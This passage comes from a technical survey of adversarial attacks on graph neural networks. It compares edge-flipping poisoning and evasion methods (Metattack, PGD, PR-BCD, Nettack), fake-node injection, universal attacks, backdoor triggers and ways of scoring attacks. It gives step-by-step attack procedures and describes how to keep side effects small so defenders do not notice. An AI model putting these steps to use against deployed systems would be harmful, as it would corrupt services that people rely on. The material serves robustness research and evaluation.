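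They also tested an attack that could flip both edges and words. On Citeseer, with a budget of 10%, it caused slightly less damage than an attack restricted to edges (37.2% against 38.6%). Their explanation is that flipping a word uses as much of the budget as flipping an edge but probably does less harm.

### The damage is in the weights

Most of the changes that Meta-Self made to Cora-ML were new links between papers of different classes:

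| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| Edge added | 9.4% | 71.4% |

This pattern is expected on a homophilous graph, but it doesn't explain why the attack works so well. DICE makes only the two kinds of change that should reduce accuracy, yet it raised the GCN's misclassification rate by 1.4 points, compared with 7.9 for Meta-Self. Zügner and Günnemann looked for other patterns and found that the added edges were slightly more likely to join nodes that had few links and had been further apart than average. But no property they measured clearly distinguished added edges from original ones, and they did not determine what makes the added edges so destructive.

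Another experiment located the damage. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges and trained one model on the clean graph and one on the attacked graph. They then ran each model on both graphs and measured its accuracy:

| | Model trained on the clean graph | Model trained on the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Run on the clean graph | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Run on the attacked graph | 0.83 | 0.49 |

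Replacing the clean graph with the attacked one lowered the first model's accuracy by only two points, while replacing the clean weights with the poisoned ones lowered it by 33 points, even on the clean graph. A defender who found and deleted the false edges would therefore gain almost nothing without retraining the model.

A trained GCN is still vulnerable to later changes to the graph, despite the 0.83. Metattack chose its flips to spoil the training, and flips aimed at fixed weights do far more harm to a trained model. How much of the damage comes through training also varies between experiments. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), Metattack's changes to 5% of the edges in Cora raised the misclassification rate of a GCN with clean weights from 18.2% to 22.7%. Zügner and Günnemann found a smaller effect on fixed weights with five times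 the budget.

### Many flips at once

Xu and colleagues study the global evasion attacker, who has the trained model's weights and can ignore training. Without that inner problem, each gradient takes much less time to compute, so the attacker can adjust many possible flips together. Their attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising under a constraint.

Instead of deciding at once whether to flip a pair, the attacker gives each pair a number s between 0 and 1. An absent edge then has weight s, and an existing edge has weight 1 − s. The GCN can run on this weighted graph, and its loss now changes smoothly with every s. The attack proceeds like this:

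1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to all the values of s.
2. Move each s a little in the direction that makes the model's predictions worse.
3. Project the values back onto the allowed set, in which each lies between 0 and 1 and the total is at most the budget.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3. Xu and colleagues used 200 rounds.
5. Treat each s as a probability and draw 20 random sets of flips. Keep the most damaging set that is within the budget.

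For the projection in step 3, the attacker first cuts the values off at 0 and 1. If their total still exceeds the budget, he subtracts the same number μ from each of the uncut values and cuts them off again, choosing μ so that the total equals the budget. Suppose the budget is one flip and three pairs have reached 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With μ = 0.45, they become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Either of the first two pairs could still be flipped, and the next gradient step may reverse their order. A greedy attack would already have flipped the first pair and could not undo it.

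In step 5, about 19% of the draws would include both flips. The attacker discards these draws because they exceed the budget.

Xu and colleagues tested PGD with cross-entropy and with the Carlini-Wagner loss. For comparison, they ran a greedy attack that follows the gradient one flip at a time without retraining. Each attack changed 5% of the edges. The table gives the percentage of test papers that a GCN with fixed weights mislabelled.

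| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Metattack (Meta-Self) | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 27.8 | 37.1 |

Larger budgets helped, though with falling returns. PGD with cross-entropy reached about 33% on Cora with 10% of the edges and 40% with 20%.

PGD's lead over the greedy attack seems to depend on the loss. When Geisler and colleagues later used the best loss for each method, the greedy attack did slightly more damage on Cora-ML, even though PGD can revise its earlier choices. With 10% of the edges changed, a GCN's accuracy was 64.1% after the greedy attack and 66.2% after PGD.

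Xu and colleagues also propose a min-max attack on a model that can retrain. It alternates between 20 training steps, which adjust the weights to reduce the damage, and one PGD step, which adjusts the flips to increase it. Against a retrained GCN on Cora, the best version produced an error rate of 30.8%, compared with 29.6% for Metattack. On Citeseer, the rates were 39.6% and 39.7%. Xu and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't quite fair, because the retrained weights may themselves be poor and add to the errors.

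### Graphs with millions of nodes

PGD needs a value for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the graph's size. Geisler and colleagues compare the full adjacency matrix with a list of only the edges that exist:

| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | List of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| Larger citation graph | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
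| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers 100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

The attack needs several times as much memory as the matrix itself and uses about 20 GB on PubMed. But nearly all the values of s end up at zero, because the budget allows flips for only a tiny fraction of the pairs. Geisler and colleagues' attack, Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), therefore keeps only a random block of pairs in memory at any time.

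In each round, the attacker takes a PGD step on the pairs in the block and projects them onto the budget, which sets many of them to zero. He replaces these with new random pairs and keeps the rest. If more than half of the block is still above zero, he also discards the pairs with the lowest values until half of the block is free. After a set number of rounds, he stops drawing new pairs and fine-tunes the ones he has. In the last stage, according to *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), a paper that builds on PR-BCD, he draws several samples and keeps the best.

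Most pairs never enter the block. When Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PR-BCD on the citation graph with 169,000 papers, they used blocks of a million pairs and fixed the block after 200 rounds. The graph has about 14 billion pairs, so the attack considered fewer than 1.5% of them. The attack can still work because many different sets of flips do similar damage, and the attacker needs only one.

On Cora-ML, where both methods fit into memory, Geisler and colleagues found PR-BCD slightly stronger than PGD. After changes to 10% of the edges, accuracy was 64.5% under PR-BCD and 66.2% under PGD. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though extra rounds could make up for a small block. On the graph with 169,000 papers, training a GCN and attacking it took less than two minutes in total.

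On Products, changing about 2% of the edges, or more than a million, pushed accuracy below 60%, the level of a neural network that doesn't use edges at all.

For Papers 100M, Geisler and colleagues attacked only single nodes. A global attack needs the predictions for all attacked nodes and their gradients, so the victim model's memory use limits how large a graph can be attacked. Training a three-layer GCN on Products already takes roughly 30 GB of memory. Geisler and colleagues also note that the attack works only if the victim is at least approximately differentiable, and that it may miss a more damaging set of flips.

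### PGD as a poisoning attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues apply PGD to poisoning in an attack called Meta-PGD. The attacker trains a model on the weighted graph, computes the meta-gradient through the whole training run, and uses it to adjust all the values of s together. Unlike Metattack, Meta-PGD can undo an early choice that later turns out badly. Each step still needs a complete training run, but the number of steps no longer depends on the budget, so an attacker using 200 steps would train 200 times whether he wanted 400 flips or 4,000.

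Memory is a problem here too, because Meta-PGD stores a value for every pair of nodes and also has to trace the weights back through training. *Poisoning × Evasion* reduces the memory needed for the pairs by using PR-BCD's random blocks for poisoning as well. To reduce the memory needed for the tracing, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest training for fewer steps. Zügner and Günnemann had tried this with Metattack, using 10 steps instead of 100. With 5% of the edges changed, the shorter training raised a GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML from 24.5% to 29.7% but lowered it on Citeseer from 34.6% to 29.9%.

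### A few permitted accounts

All of these attackers can change edges anywhere in the graph. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, consider this unrealistic. In a social network, an attacker might control a few bots but is unlikely to control a celebrity's account. The attacker in their paper changes the features of only 1% of the nodes, which is 27 papers in Cora, and cannot change the nodes with the most edges. The attacker also can't see the model's weights or predictions, so must use only the graph to choose which nodes to change.

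Ma and colleagues first work out which nodes an attacker with full knowledge would choose. Under simplifying assumptions about the GCN and the labels, they prove that the expected effect of a small feature change at node i on the total loss is proportional to

I_i = Σ_j [M^L]_ji

where L is the number of layers. M describes a random walk that moves from a node to one of its neighbours or stays where it is, all with equal probability, and [M^L]_ji is the probability that a walk from j is at i after L steps. I_i is therefore the expected number of walks that end at i if one walk starts at every node. For three papers in a row, a–b–c, and two steps, the scores are 0.86, 1.28 and 0.86, so b is the best choice. The calculation needs nothing from the model except its number of layers, and Ma and colleagues found that a wrong guess at this number did little harm.

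Choosing the nodes with the highest scores raised the loss as predicted, but accuracy soon stopped falling as the feature changes grew stronger. The highest-scoring nodes often lie close together and influence the same neighbours, so changing a second one mostly adds to the loss on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Suppose changing one node can cause mistakes on 10 others, changing a second on 9, and changing a third on 5. If the first and second have 8 of those mistakes in common, changing both causes 11 in total. Changing the first and third causes 15 if they have none in common.

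A corrected version takes this into account. For each node, the attacker lists the 30 nodes most likely to influence it. The attacker then picks the permitted node that appears on the most lists, deletes those lists, rules out the chosen node's neighbours and repeats. When Ma and colleagues used strong changes against a GCN on Citeseer, this method raised the loss the least of all the methods they compared but lowered accuracy the most.

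The table shows accuracies on Cora when the 10% of nodes with the most edges are off limits to the attacker. JK-Net is a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers. Here it had seven layers, and the GCN had two.

| How the attacker chooses nodes | GCN | JK-Net |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| At random | 81.3% | 68.8% |
| Most edges among those permitted | 78.2% | 60.7% |
| Random-walk score | 79.5% | 71.2% |
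| Corrected score | 78.5% | 52.7% |

The drop of 33.5 points for JK-Net is the largest that Ma and colleagues report. Against the GCN, picking the permitted nodes with the most edges worked just as well as their attack. The number of layers probably explains much of the difference between the two models, because a changed node can influence others up to seven hops away in JK-Net but only two hops away in the GCN.

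The attack wasn't entirely black-box in these experiments, because Ma and colleagues used the victim model's gradients to decide which features to change and in which direction. They averaged the gradients over all nodes and changed the 2% of features with the largest averages. They argue that a real attacker could get such coarse information from knowing the subject. The experiments therefore test how well an attacker can choose nodes, but not features, without access to the model.

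### Fake accounts

A global attacker can also add fake nodes, such as fake accounts, to the graph. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* argues that modifying the existing graph is of limited practical use because the attacker needs permission to edit it and widespread changes easily trigger alarms. NIPA, the global injection attack in Jin and colleagues' list, uses reinforcement learning to place its fake nodes.

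A global attacker wants each fake node to affect as many real ones as possible, but in a GCN, adding links to a fake node reduces the weight of each link. Suppose a fake node links to papers that each have three real edges. With the self-edge and the new link, each paper's degree is 5. If the fake node has three links, its own degree is 4, and each link has weight 1/√(4 × 5) = 0.22. If it has 99 links, the weight falls to 1/√(100 × 5) = 0.04. The fake node then reaches 33 times as many papers, but each link has a fifth of the weight. An attacker who can choose any feature values could compensate by using larger ones. If each feature only records whether a word is present, the attacker can't increase the values and has to spread the links over more fake nodes.

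### Other things to poison

Recent papers extend poisoning to different data and models. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) examines GNNs that use large language models. It focuses on changes to edges because earlier work found them more effective than changes to features. It uses "non-targeted" in the usual sense for graphs.

*Devil's Hand* (2025) attacks systems for locally private graph learning, in which users add noise to their own data before sharing it. The attack lowered accuracy by more than 10% on average for each of three GNNs. It is hard to class as either targeted or global, because the paper reports "targeted attack results" but measures them by the loss of accuracy, and the damage grows with the number of target nodes the attacker can affect.

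Other attackers leave the graph alone and change the training labels. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) tests three such attacks, LafAK, NTK and SMulti. They involve the same bilevel problem as Metattack, since the model trains after the attacker has changed its labels. To simplify the problem, they replace the GNN with a linear or kernel model. SMulti works with any number of classes, while LafAK and NTK handle only two. None of the three alters the graph's homophily much, so a defender who looks for suspicious links between different classes, which made up most of Metattack's changes, would find little.

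## What lies between one chosen node and the whole graph?

An attacker who has only a targeted attack can still go after the whole graph by attacking many nodes in turn and keeping every change. Zügner and Günnemann tried this with Nettack when they tested Metattack. For each edge flip in the budget, they picked an unlabelled node at random and let Nettack look for the flip anywhere in the graph that hurt this node most. The victim models then trained on the graph with all the flips in it. These are the misclassification rates on Citeseer, in per cent, with 5% of the edges changed:

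| Victim | Clean | DICE | Nettack on random targets | Metattack (Meta-Self) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 28.5 | 28.9 | 31.9 | 34.6 |
| Column Network | 28.3 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepWalk | 34.8 | 39.1 | 41.2 | 34.6 |

Against the GCN, Nettack did a little over half as much damage as Metattack (3.4 points versus 6.1), causing about 65 extra mistakes with 188 flips. With 1% of the edges changed, the two attacks were almost level, at 29.0% and 29.2%.

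This probably understates what a series of targeted attacks can do. Each target got one flip, while Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree plus two. The targets were also chosen at random, so more than a quarter of the flips went to papers the GCN already mislabelled. An attacker who picked easy targets and used two or three flips on each might have done better.

Nettack's lead on DeepWalk is weak evidence for targeted attacks. DICE's random changes raised DeepWalk's misclassification rate by two-thirds as much. Metattack had no effect on DeepWalk here, but it raised the rate to 45.6%, above Nettack's 41.2%, when its surrogate trained for only 10 steps.

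The comparison also covers only one graph, Citeseer, because Nettack did not finish within three days on Cora-ML or PolBlogs. With a budget of 10%, it did not finish on Citeseer either. Most of the running time comes from letting Nettack edit every node. Searching only the target's own edges would have been much faster and probably almost as effective, because direct changes usually do the most damage.

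*DeepInsight* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2021) argues that Nettack and Metattack change a graph in similar ways, since both tend to link nodes with few edges and to give the attacked nodes more common neighbours. However, the derivation treats the graph's effect on the trained weights as a constant. Metattack loses most of its power without this effect, so the argument applies mainly to a weakened version of Metattack.

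### One change for a chosen group

An attacker may want one changed graph that makes the model mislabel a whole list of nodes, such as the hundred accounts in a fraud ring. *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) uses the same method for targeted and global attacks, changing only the set S of nodes to be mislabeled, which can be one node, a group or the whole test set. The attacker adds fake nodes that start with no links or features. In each round, he adds the link and the feature for which the loss has the largest gradients. The loss is the sum, over all nodes in S, of the highest class score minus the score of the correct class.

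The table shows results for a GCN that labelled 81% of nodes in Cora correctly before the attack. The model was not retrained. In the first row, the attacker starts again from the clean graph for each node.

| Nodes attacked together | Fake nodes | New links | New links per attacked node | Accuracy on attacked nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | about 15 | 15 | 8% |
| 100 | about 68 | about 680 | 7 | 3% |
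| About 1,900 (the test set) | about 135 | 10,000 | 5 | 15% |

The number of links per attacked node fell by about two-thirds from the first row to the last, because one fake node can help attack many nodes. But the attack on the test set was not subtle, since it nearly tripled the number of edges in Cora, which has 5,429 real ones. Fake nodes with random features and links lowered accuracy to 42% on the test set but only to 79% on the group of 100, so choosing the links and features carefully mattered far more for the group.

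Wang and colleagues picked the 100 nodes at random. The accounts in a real fraud ring may lie close together, and then one change could affect several of them. When the attacker also chose which wrong class the nodes should get, the model assigned that class to between 53% and 78% of the group, depending on the graph and the version of the attack.

A shared change can help with one victim and get in the way with another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Cluster Attack*, deal with this by sorting the victims first. Their attacker gives each victim exactly one new link, to one of a few fake nodes, and doesn't link the fake nodes to each other. Choosing the links is then the same problem as dividing the victims into clusters, with one fake node per cluster. The attack works as follows:

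1. For each victim, query the model to estimate which features a fake neighbour should have to do the most harm.
2. Put victims with similar answers in the same cluster.
3. Give each cluster a fake node whose features are the average of those answers.
4. Use the remaining queries to improve the features.

Suppose one number described a fake node's features, and the most harmful values for four victims were 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. With two fake nodes, the attacker would start with 0.15 and 0.85. A single fake node at 0.5 would be far from all four harmful values. The attacker needs to see only the victims and their surroundings, and does not know what kind of model he is attacking.

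### All nodes with the same label

An attacker can also target a class, with the model's predictions determining which nodes belong to it. *GAIM* (2024) describes two such attacks. In one, the attacker tries to make the model mislabel nodes that it currently puts in the chosen class, and in the other, the attacker tries to move as many nodes as possible into that class.

The global and single-class versions of the attack both score how strongly each node can influence its neighbours' labels, and the attacker modifies the nodes with the highest scores. In a global attack, any change to a wrong label counts. An attacker who wants to move nodes out of a class considers only neighbours that the model puts in that class, and one who wants to move nodes into a class considers only changes to that class. *GAIM* calls the modified nodes "target nodes", although most graph papers would call them attacker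 nodes.

The attack that fills a class tries to make the model put all nodes in one chosen wrong class, and it has no well-known example. The attack that empties a class selects victims by their predicted label, so it also moves nodes that the model had wrongly put in the class, and some of these may end up with the correct label.

### Prepared once, used on any node

In the attacks on groups and classes, the attacker chooses the targets before computing the changes, whereas a universal attacker does most of the computation before choosing a target. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Zang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) introduced GUA, an attack that looks for a few "anchor" nodes in the existing graph. To attack a node, the attacker flips its links to all the anchors, adding those that are missing and removing those that exist.

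GUA finds the anchors like this:

1. Give every node in the graph a number, starting at zero. A number near 1 will mark an anchor.
2. Take a training node and flip its links to the anchors. If the GCN still gives it the same label, compute the smallest change to the numbers that would move it just across the nearest class boundary, and make this change.
3. Limit the numbers to between 0 and 1, and also limit their overall size so that few nodes become anchors.
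4. After going through all the training nodes, round each number to 0 or 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the anchors change the labels of 90% of the training nodes, or stop after 100 rounds.

This produced about eight anchors each on Cora and Citeseer, and 27 on PolBlogs. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose label changed when the attacker targeted them one at a time. FGA and Nettack could make the same number of changes per node, but the changes could differ between targets.

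| How the attacker chooses the changes | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUA | 84.2 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| Anchors: the model's most confident nodes in one class | 79.6 | 73.5 | 36.1 |
| Anchors: random nodes | 22.0 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
| FGA, separately for each target | 89.7 | 84.8 | 57.7 |
| Nettack, separately for each target | 86.1 | 77.1 | 76.9 |

Reusing the same anchors made the attack only slightly less successful on the two citation graphs. On PolBlogs, where nodes have many more links, GUA was much less successful than Nettack. Zang and colleagues also list Metattack, which changed only 16.2% of the labels on Cora, but the comparison is uneven because Metattack had 53 flips for the whole graph, while GUA had about eight for each node.

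GUA is less universal than its name suggests, because its anchors nearly always belong to one class. On Cora, 99.9% of the successful attacks moved the target into that class. The attack changed the labels of 96.5% of the nodes outside the anchors' class and none of those inside it. A typical paper in Cora has about four links, so eight new neighbours of one class outnumber the real ones. This also explains why using confidently classified nodes from one class as anchors works almost as well as GUA's search.

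GUA accepts any wrong class, but in practice it works much like the universal attack of Dai and colleagues. In that attack, the attacker fixes the class beforehand and strengthens a few attacker nodes of that class with fake nodes, whose features he chooses using 20 other nodes as practice victims. With three attacker nodes on Cora, the attack succeeded on about 84% of victims, averaged over the seven classes and leaving out victims that already belonged to the chosen class. The rate ranged from 55% to 95% depending on the class, and on Citeseer one class reached 98% with a single attacker node. The comparable figure for GUA on Cora is 96.5%, but GUA changes about eight links per victim instead of three and can use whichever class works best.

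An attacker who doesn't control suitable accounts can create them. *GUAP* (Zang, Chen and Yuan, 2023) uses a "patch" of fake nodes in place of the anchors. With 29 fake nodes, the attack changed the labels of 91.4% of targets on Cora. The patch nodes' features are random, and redrawing them made no difference. But the success rate fell to 28.3% without the links that the attack had learned to add to the patch. The patch probably works by bringing the real papers linked to it within two hops of the target. The drawback is that a paper with four real links may suddenly gain up to 29 new ones.

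### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker also picks the victims late, but prepares the attack by poisoning the training data. The attacker attaches a trigger, such as a small cluster of fake nodes with unusual features, to some training nodes so that the model learns to associate it with one class. After training, the model labels nodes without the trigger as usual. If the attacker then attaches the trigger to any other node, the model assigns that node to the chosen class.

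To the victim, a backdoor attack looks much like the universal attack of Dai and colleagues, since in both cases a few new links produce a label that the attacker chose in advance. But a backdoor exists only because the attacker interfered with training, so retraining without the poisoned nodes should remove it. Retraining on clean data may not help against a universal attack, which exploits what a GCN has learned without any tampering.

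A backdoor doesn't fit the usual definition of a targeted or a global attack well. All future victims share the same poisoned training graph, as in a global attack, but the attacker wants accuracy on every other node to stay high. The attacker also doesn't need to know which nodes will be victims when poisoning the data, whereas Zügner and colleagues define Nettack's problem for a target node that is already given.

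### What happens to the other nodes

A targeted attack can also change the labels of nearby nodes that the attacker did not target. To prevent this, Cluster Attack penalizes changes to the labels of nodes close to the victims, and GUAP's patch is trained to leave the labels of all nodes except the target unchanged. The reason Zang and colleagues give is that a visible drop in overall accuracy would alert the defender.

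They also measured how attacking one target at a time changed a GCN's overall accuracy. The table shows these side effects in percentage points. In this test, FGA could change only links to the patch.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUA | −0.07 | −0.07 | +0.38 |
| GUAP | −0.11 | −0.15 | +0.36 |
| FGA | −0.66 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| A patch with very many random links | −46.03 | −48.47 | −17.26 |

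The three real attacks had small side effects. Even FGA, which is not designed to protect other nodes, lowered accuracy by less than one point. Zang and colleagues explain that most nodes have enough good neighbours to withstand one bad one. The last row shows that a crude targeted attack can become a global one. Each possible link to the patch existed with a probability of one half, which on Cora means roughly 39,000 new links in a graph with about 5,300 real ones. Accuracy fell by more than half, yet the patch made the model misclassify fewer targets than GUAP did (68.8% against 91.4%).

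Overall accuracy can miss side effects, because new mistakes on some nodes can cancel out corrections on others. Counting how many other predicted labels changed would be more informative. The results also come from a GCN with fixed weights. If the GCN is retrained on the altered graph, a change near one node can affect distant nodes through the weights, as in Metattack.

Models that learn each node's position from the graph may be more exposed, since the patch can influence what they learn about every node. GUAP's patch lowered DeepWalk's overall accuracy by 41 points on Cora and 22 on Citeseer, but it raised the accuracy of node2vec, a close relative of DeepWalk, by 3 and 4 points. Zang and colleagues call the increase surprising and don't explain the drop, so it is unclear whether the patch or something else in the DeepWalk runs caused the drop. In attacks on single targets, Wang and colleagues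 report that adding three fake nodes caused no noticeable change in the overall mix of labels, though this is a coarse test.

### From one node to all nodes

The table orders the attacks roughly by how many nodes the attacker wants one changed graph to affect.

| Attack | Nodes attacked with one graph | Who chooses them, and when | What the victims share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1 | the attacker, at the start | nothing |
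| Universal | 1 in the experiments | the attacker, after preparing the attack | anchors, patch or attacker nodes, but not the links to them |
| Backdoor | any that carry the trigger | the attacker, after training | the poisoned training data, but not the attached triggers |
| Fake nodes against a group | 100 in the experiments | the attacker, at the start | the whole change |
| Nettack on random targets | up to 188 on Citeseer | chance, one for each flip | the whole change |
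| Emptying a class | about 390 for an average class on Cora | the attacker names the class, and the model's labels determine the nodes | the whole change |
| Metattack | all unlabelled nodes | nobody, since every node counts | the whole change |

Jin and colleagues define attacks on a small set of target nodes and attacks on the whole test set. An attack on a class of 390 papers fits neither definition, because the class is not small but leaves out most of the graph. For the attacker, it still resembles a global attack in the most important way, because one budget has to cover many nodes.

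Universal attacks are harder to place. GUA works on nearly any single node outside the anchors' class, but it may not work on all of them at once. Each new victim adds a link to every anchor, and a GCN gives less weight to the links of well-connected nodes. Suppose every node starts with four links and the attacker connects one victim to eight anchors. In one round of mixing, the anchors have a combined weight of 0.91 in the victim's sum, against 0.57 for the victim and its real neighbours. If the attacker connects 100 victims to the same anchors, the anchors' combined weight in each victim's sum falls to 0.22, which is less than that of the real neighbours.

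## How is the success of each kind of attack measured?

Researchers score both kinds of attack by counting misclassified nodes, but the counts come from different experiments:

| Step | Targeted attack | Global attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Split the nodes into labelled and test nodes, and train a model on the clean graph | The same |
| Choose the nodes to score | Pick a sample of test nodes, usually ones that the model labels correctly | Use all test nodes |
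| Attack | Change a fresh copy of the graph for each target | Make one changed graph per split |
| Retrain (poisoning only) | At least once per target | At least once per split |
| Score | Share of targets mislabelled, or their margins | Accuracy or misclassification rate over all test nodes |
| Repeat | With new splits | With new splits |

Poisoning experiments take far more computation for targeted attacks than for non-targeted ones, because the victim model has to train on a different graph for every target. Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 targets in each of five splits and averaged over ten training runs, so each poisoning figure for Nettack required about 2,000 trained models. With the same numbers of splits and runs, Zügner and Günnemann needed only 50 models per figure for Metattack. Evasion needs no retraining, so Finkelshtein and colleagues could attack every test node in turn.

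A success rate shows only whether each attack worked, so Zügner and colleagues also plotted the classification margin of every target as a separate dot. An average margin is less useful because one large positive margin can outweigh several negative ones. If four targets have margins of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.15, although the model mislabels three of them.

### Mistakes that need no attack

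In most targeted experiments, the model labels all the targets correctly before the attack. With poisoning, a model retrained from new random weights may mislabel a few targets even on an unchanged graph, especially targets with low margins, so counting every mistake as a success can overstate the attack's effect.

Zügner and colleagues checked for this. They chose targets that their surrogate had labelled correctly, then trained a separate GCN on the clean graph, which labelled only 90% of the Cora-ML targets correctly. An attack that did nothing would therefore have had a 10% "success rate". Ngo and colleagues select targets with the victim model, but they too train a new model after each poisoning attack. Their poisoning rates for an ordinary GCN are mostly a little higher than their evasion rates, and retraining alone could account for part of the difference. Retraining on the clean graph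 and counting the mislabelled targets would show how much.

A global experiment needs a clean figure for the same reason.

The pseudocode of Ngo and colleagues contradicts their text. In the text, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction for a target that the model originally classified correctly. In the pseudocode, a target scores 1 if the prediction still matches the true class, and the "success rate" is the average score. If an attack makes the model misclassify 15 of 50 targets, the success rate is 30% under the text's definition but 70% under the pseudocode's. The text is right, because the published results are misclassification rates, which are higher for stronger attacks.

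### Which nodes to attack

Some nodes are much easier to attack than others, so the choice of targets affects the result. These are the targets per split in three studies:

- Zügner and colleagues took 40 correctly labelled nodes for Nettack: the 10 with the highest margins, the 10 with the lowest margins and 20 at random.
- Mujkanovic and colleagues took 120 nodes, with 20 from each of six degree groups: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8–10 and 15–25 edges.
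- Ngo and colleagues took 50 correctly labelled nodes: 10 each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the highest margin and the lowest margin, and 10 at random.

Nettack's rule gives a lot of weight to extreme margins. The 10 nodes with the lowest margins are less than 1% of the test nodes in Cora-ML but a quarter of the targets, and a very small change may mislabel them. The 10 nodes with the highest margins partly offset this. The rule also doesn't account for degree. Most papers in a citation graph have few links, so the 20 random targets will include few well-connected ones. Ngo and colleagues argue that this inflates success rates, and they describe the rule as the de facto standard in the field.

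How much a target's number of links affects the success rate depends on the budget, which is the number of changes the attacker may make. Zügner and colleagues give well-connected targets a larger budget, while Ngo and colleagues allow the same one to five changes for every target. Five false links can outweigh a paper's two real ones but may hardly affect a paper with a hundred. Including the 10 best-connected nodes therefore lowers the overall success rate, and including the 10 with the fewest links probably raises it.

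Mujkanovic and colleagues spread their targets evenly over the degree groups, but don't control for margins. A third of the targets have at least eight edges, although nodes in their version of Cora-ML have about four on average. They set the budget as a percentage of each target's degree, which they consider fair to nodes of every degree. They found that the number of changes needed to make the model misclassify a node is usually proportional to its degree.

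An invented attack shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose it has the success rates in the second column:

| Kind of target | Success rate | Number under Nettack's rule | Number in the 50-node sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Highest margin | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Random | 80% | 20 | 10 |
| Highest degree | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Lowest degree | 90% | 0 | 10 |
| All targets together | | 77.5% | 66% |

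The same attack scores 77.5% under one rule and 66% under the other. Only the random targets are a fair sample of the correctly labelled nodes, so the success rate on them, 80%, rather than either of those scores, estimates the share of such nodes that the attacker could make the network misclassify. If a paper reports each group separately, readers can see both the typical case and the hard ones.

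### The trials behind one number

Ngo and colleagues used five splits, with three runs per split and 50 attacks per run, so each of their main rates is based on 750 attacks. In evasion attacks on a GCN on Cora with one edge change allowed, Nettack caused misclassification in 222 of the 750 attacks (29.60%) and PR-BCD in 241 (32.13%), a difference of 19 attacks.

If all 750 attacks were independent, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about 2.4. The gap of 2.5 points would then be too small to show which attack is stronger. But the attacks aren't independent, because the three runs in a split share the same training nodes, and the best-connected node in one run is probably a target in the next. The 750 attacks therefore provide less information than 750 independent ones would. Both methods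 are tested on the same splits, though, which makes them easier to compare. A paper could use this by reporting the difference between the two attacks in each split.

The "±" after a rate can also mean different things. Ngo and colleagues recommend reporting standard deviations, which measure how much the repetitions differ. Zügner and Günnemann give 95% confidence intervals for the mean, which narrow with more repetitions. With 15 independent repetitions and a standard deviation of 5 points, the confidence interval would be only about ±2.5 points. Ngo and colleagues print Nettack's result as "29.60 ± 0.05", but the 0.05 is almost certainly a fraction, meaning 5 percentage points, because their results for a defended model have values such as ±4.77.

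### Curves over many budgets

To see how quickly a model fails as the attacker makes more changes, Mujkanovic and colleagues measure accuracy over a range of budgets, up to 15% of all edges for global attacks and 200% of the target's degree for targeted ones. They want to measure the model's robustness, not to rank attacks, so they run several attacks and keep the most damaging result for each budget.

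An attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget, so the result for each budget also takes into account attacks that use less. If the best attack found with a budget of 4% of the edges leaves an accuracy of 70%, and the best found with 6% leaves 71%, the curve shows 70% for both. This gives an envelope curve, which never rises as the budget grows.

A single run of a greedy attack is enough to draw such a curve. For example, the first 100 flips of a Metattack run with a budget of 399 are also its result for a budget of 100. PGD adjusts all its flips together, so it needs a separate run for each budget.

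Mujkanovic and colleagues summarise a curve in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). A larger area means a more robust model. The AUC also penalises a defence that lowers accuracy on the clean graph, because the defence's curve starts lower.

The area under the curve works well for targeted attacks because the curve eventually reaches zero. Suppose a model labels all the targets correctly before the attack, half of them when the budget is 50% of the degree, 10% when it is 100%, and none from 150% onwards. With budgets written as 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and straight lines between the points, the area is 0.375 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.55. Larger budgets would add nothing to the area. In the experiments of Mujkanovic and colleagues, nearly all targets were misclassified before the budget reached 200%.

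A global attack has no such natural stopping point. Accuracy keeps falling even at budgets so large that the changed graph barely resembles the original, and which model looks more robust can depend on the largest budget tested. This invented example includes an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a neural network that uses only the nodes' features, so changes to the edges can't affect it.

| Edges changed | Model P | Model Q | MLP |
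|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 78% | 60% |
| 5% | 72% | 72% | 60% |
| 10% | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| 15% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

For budgets up to 5%, P's average accuracy is 78% and Q's is 75%. For budgets up to 10%, both average 72%. For budgets up to 15%, P averages 66% and Q averages 69%.

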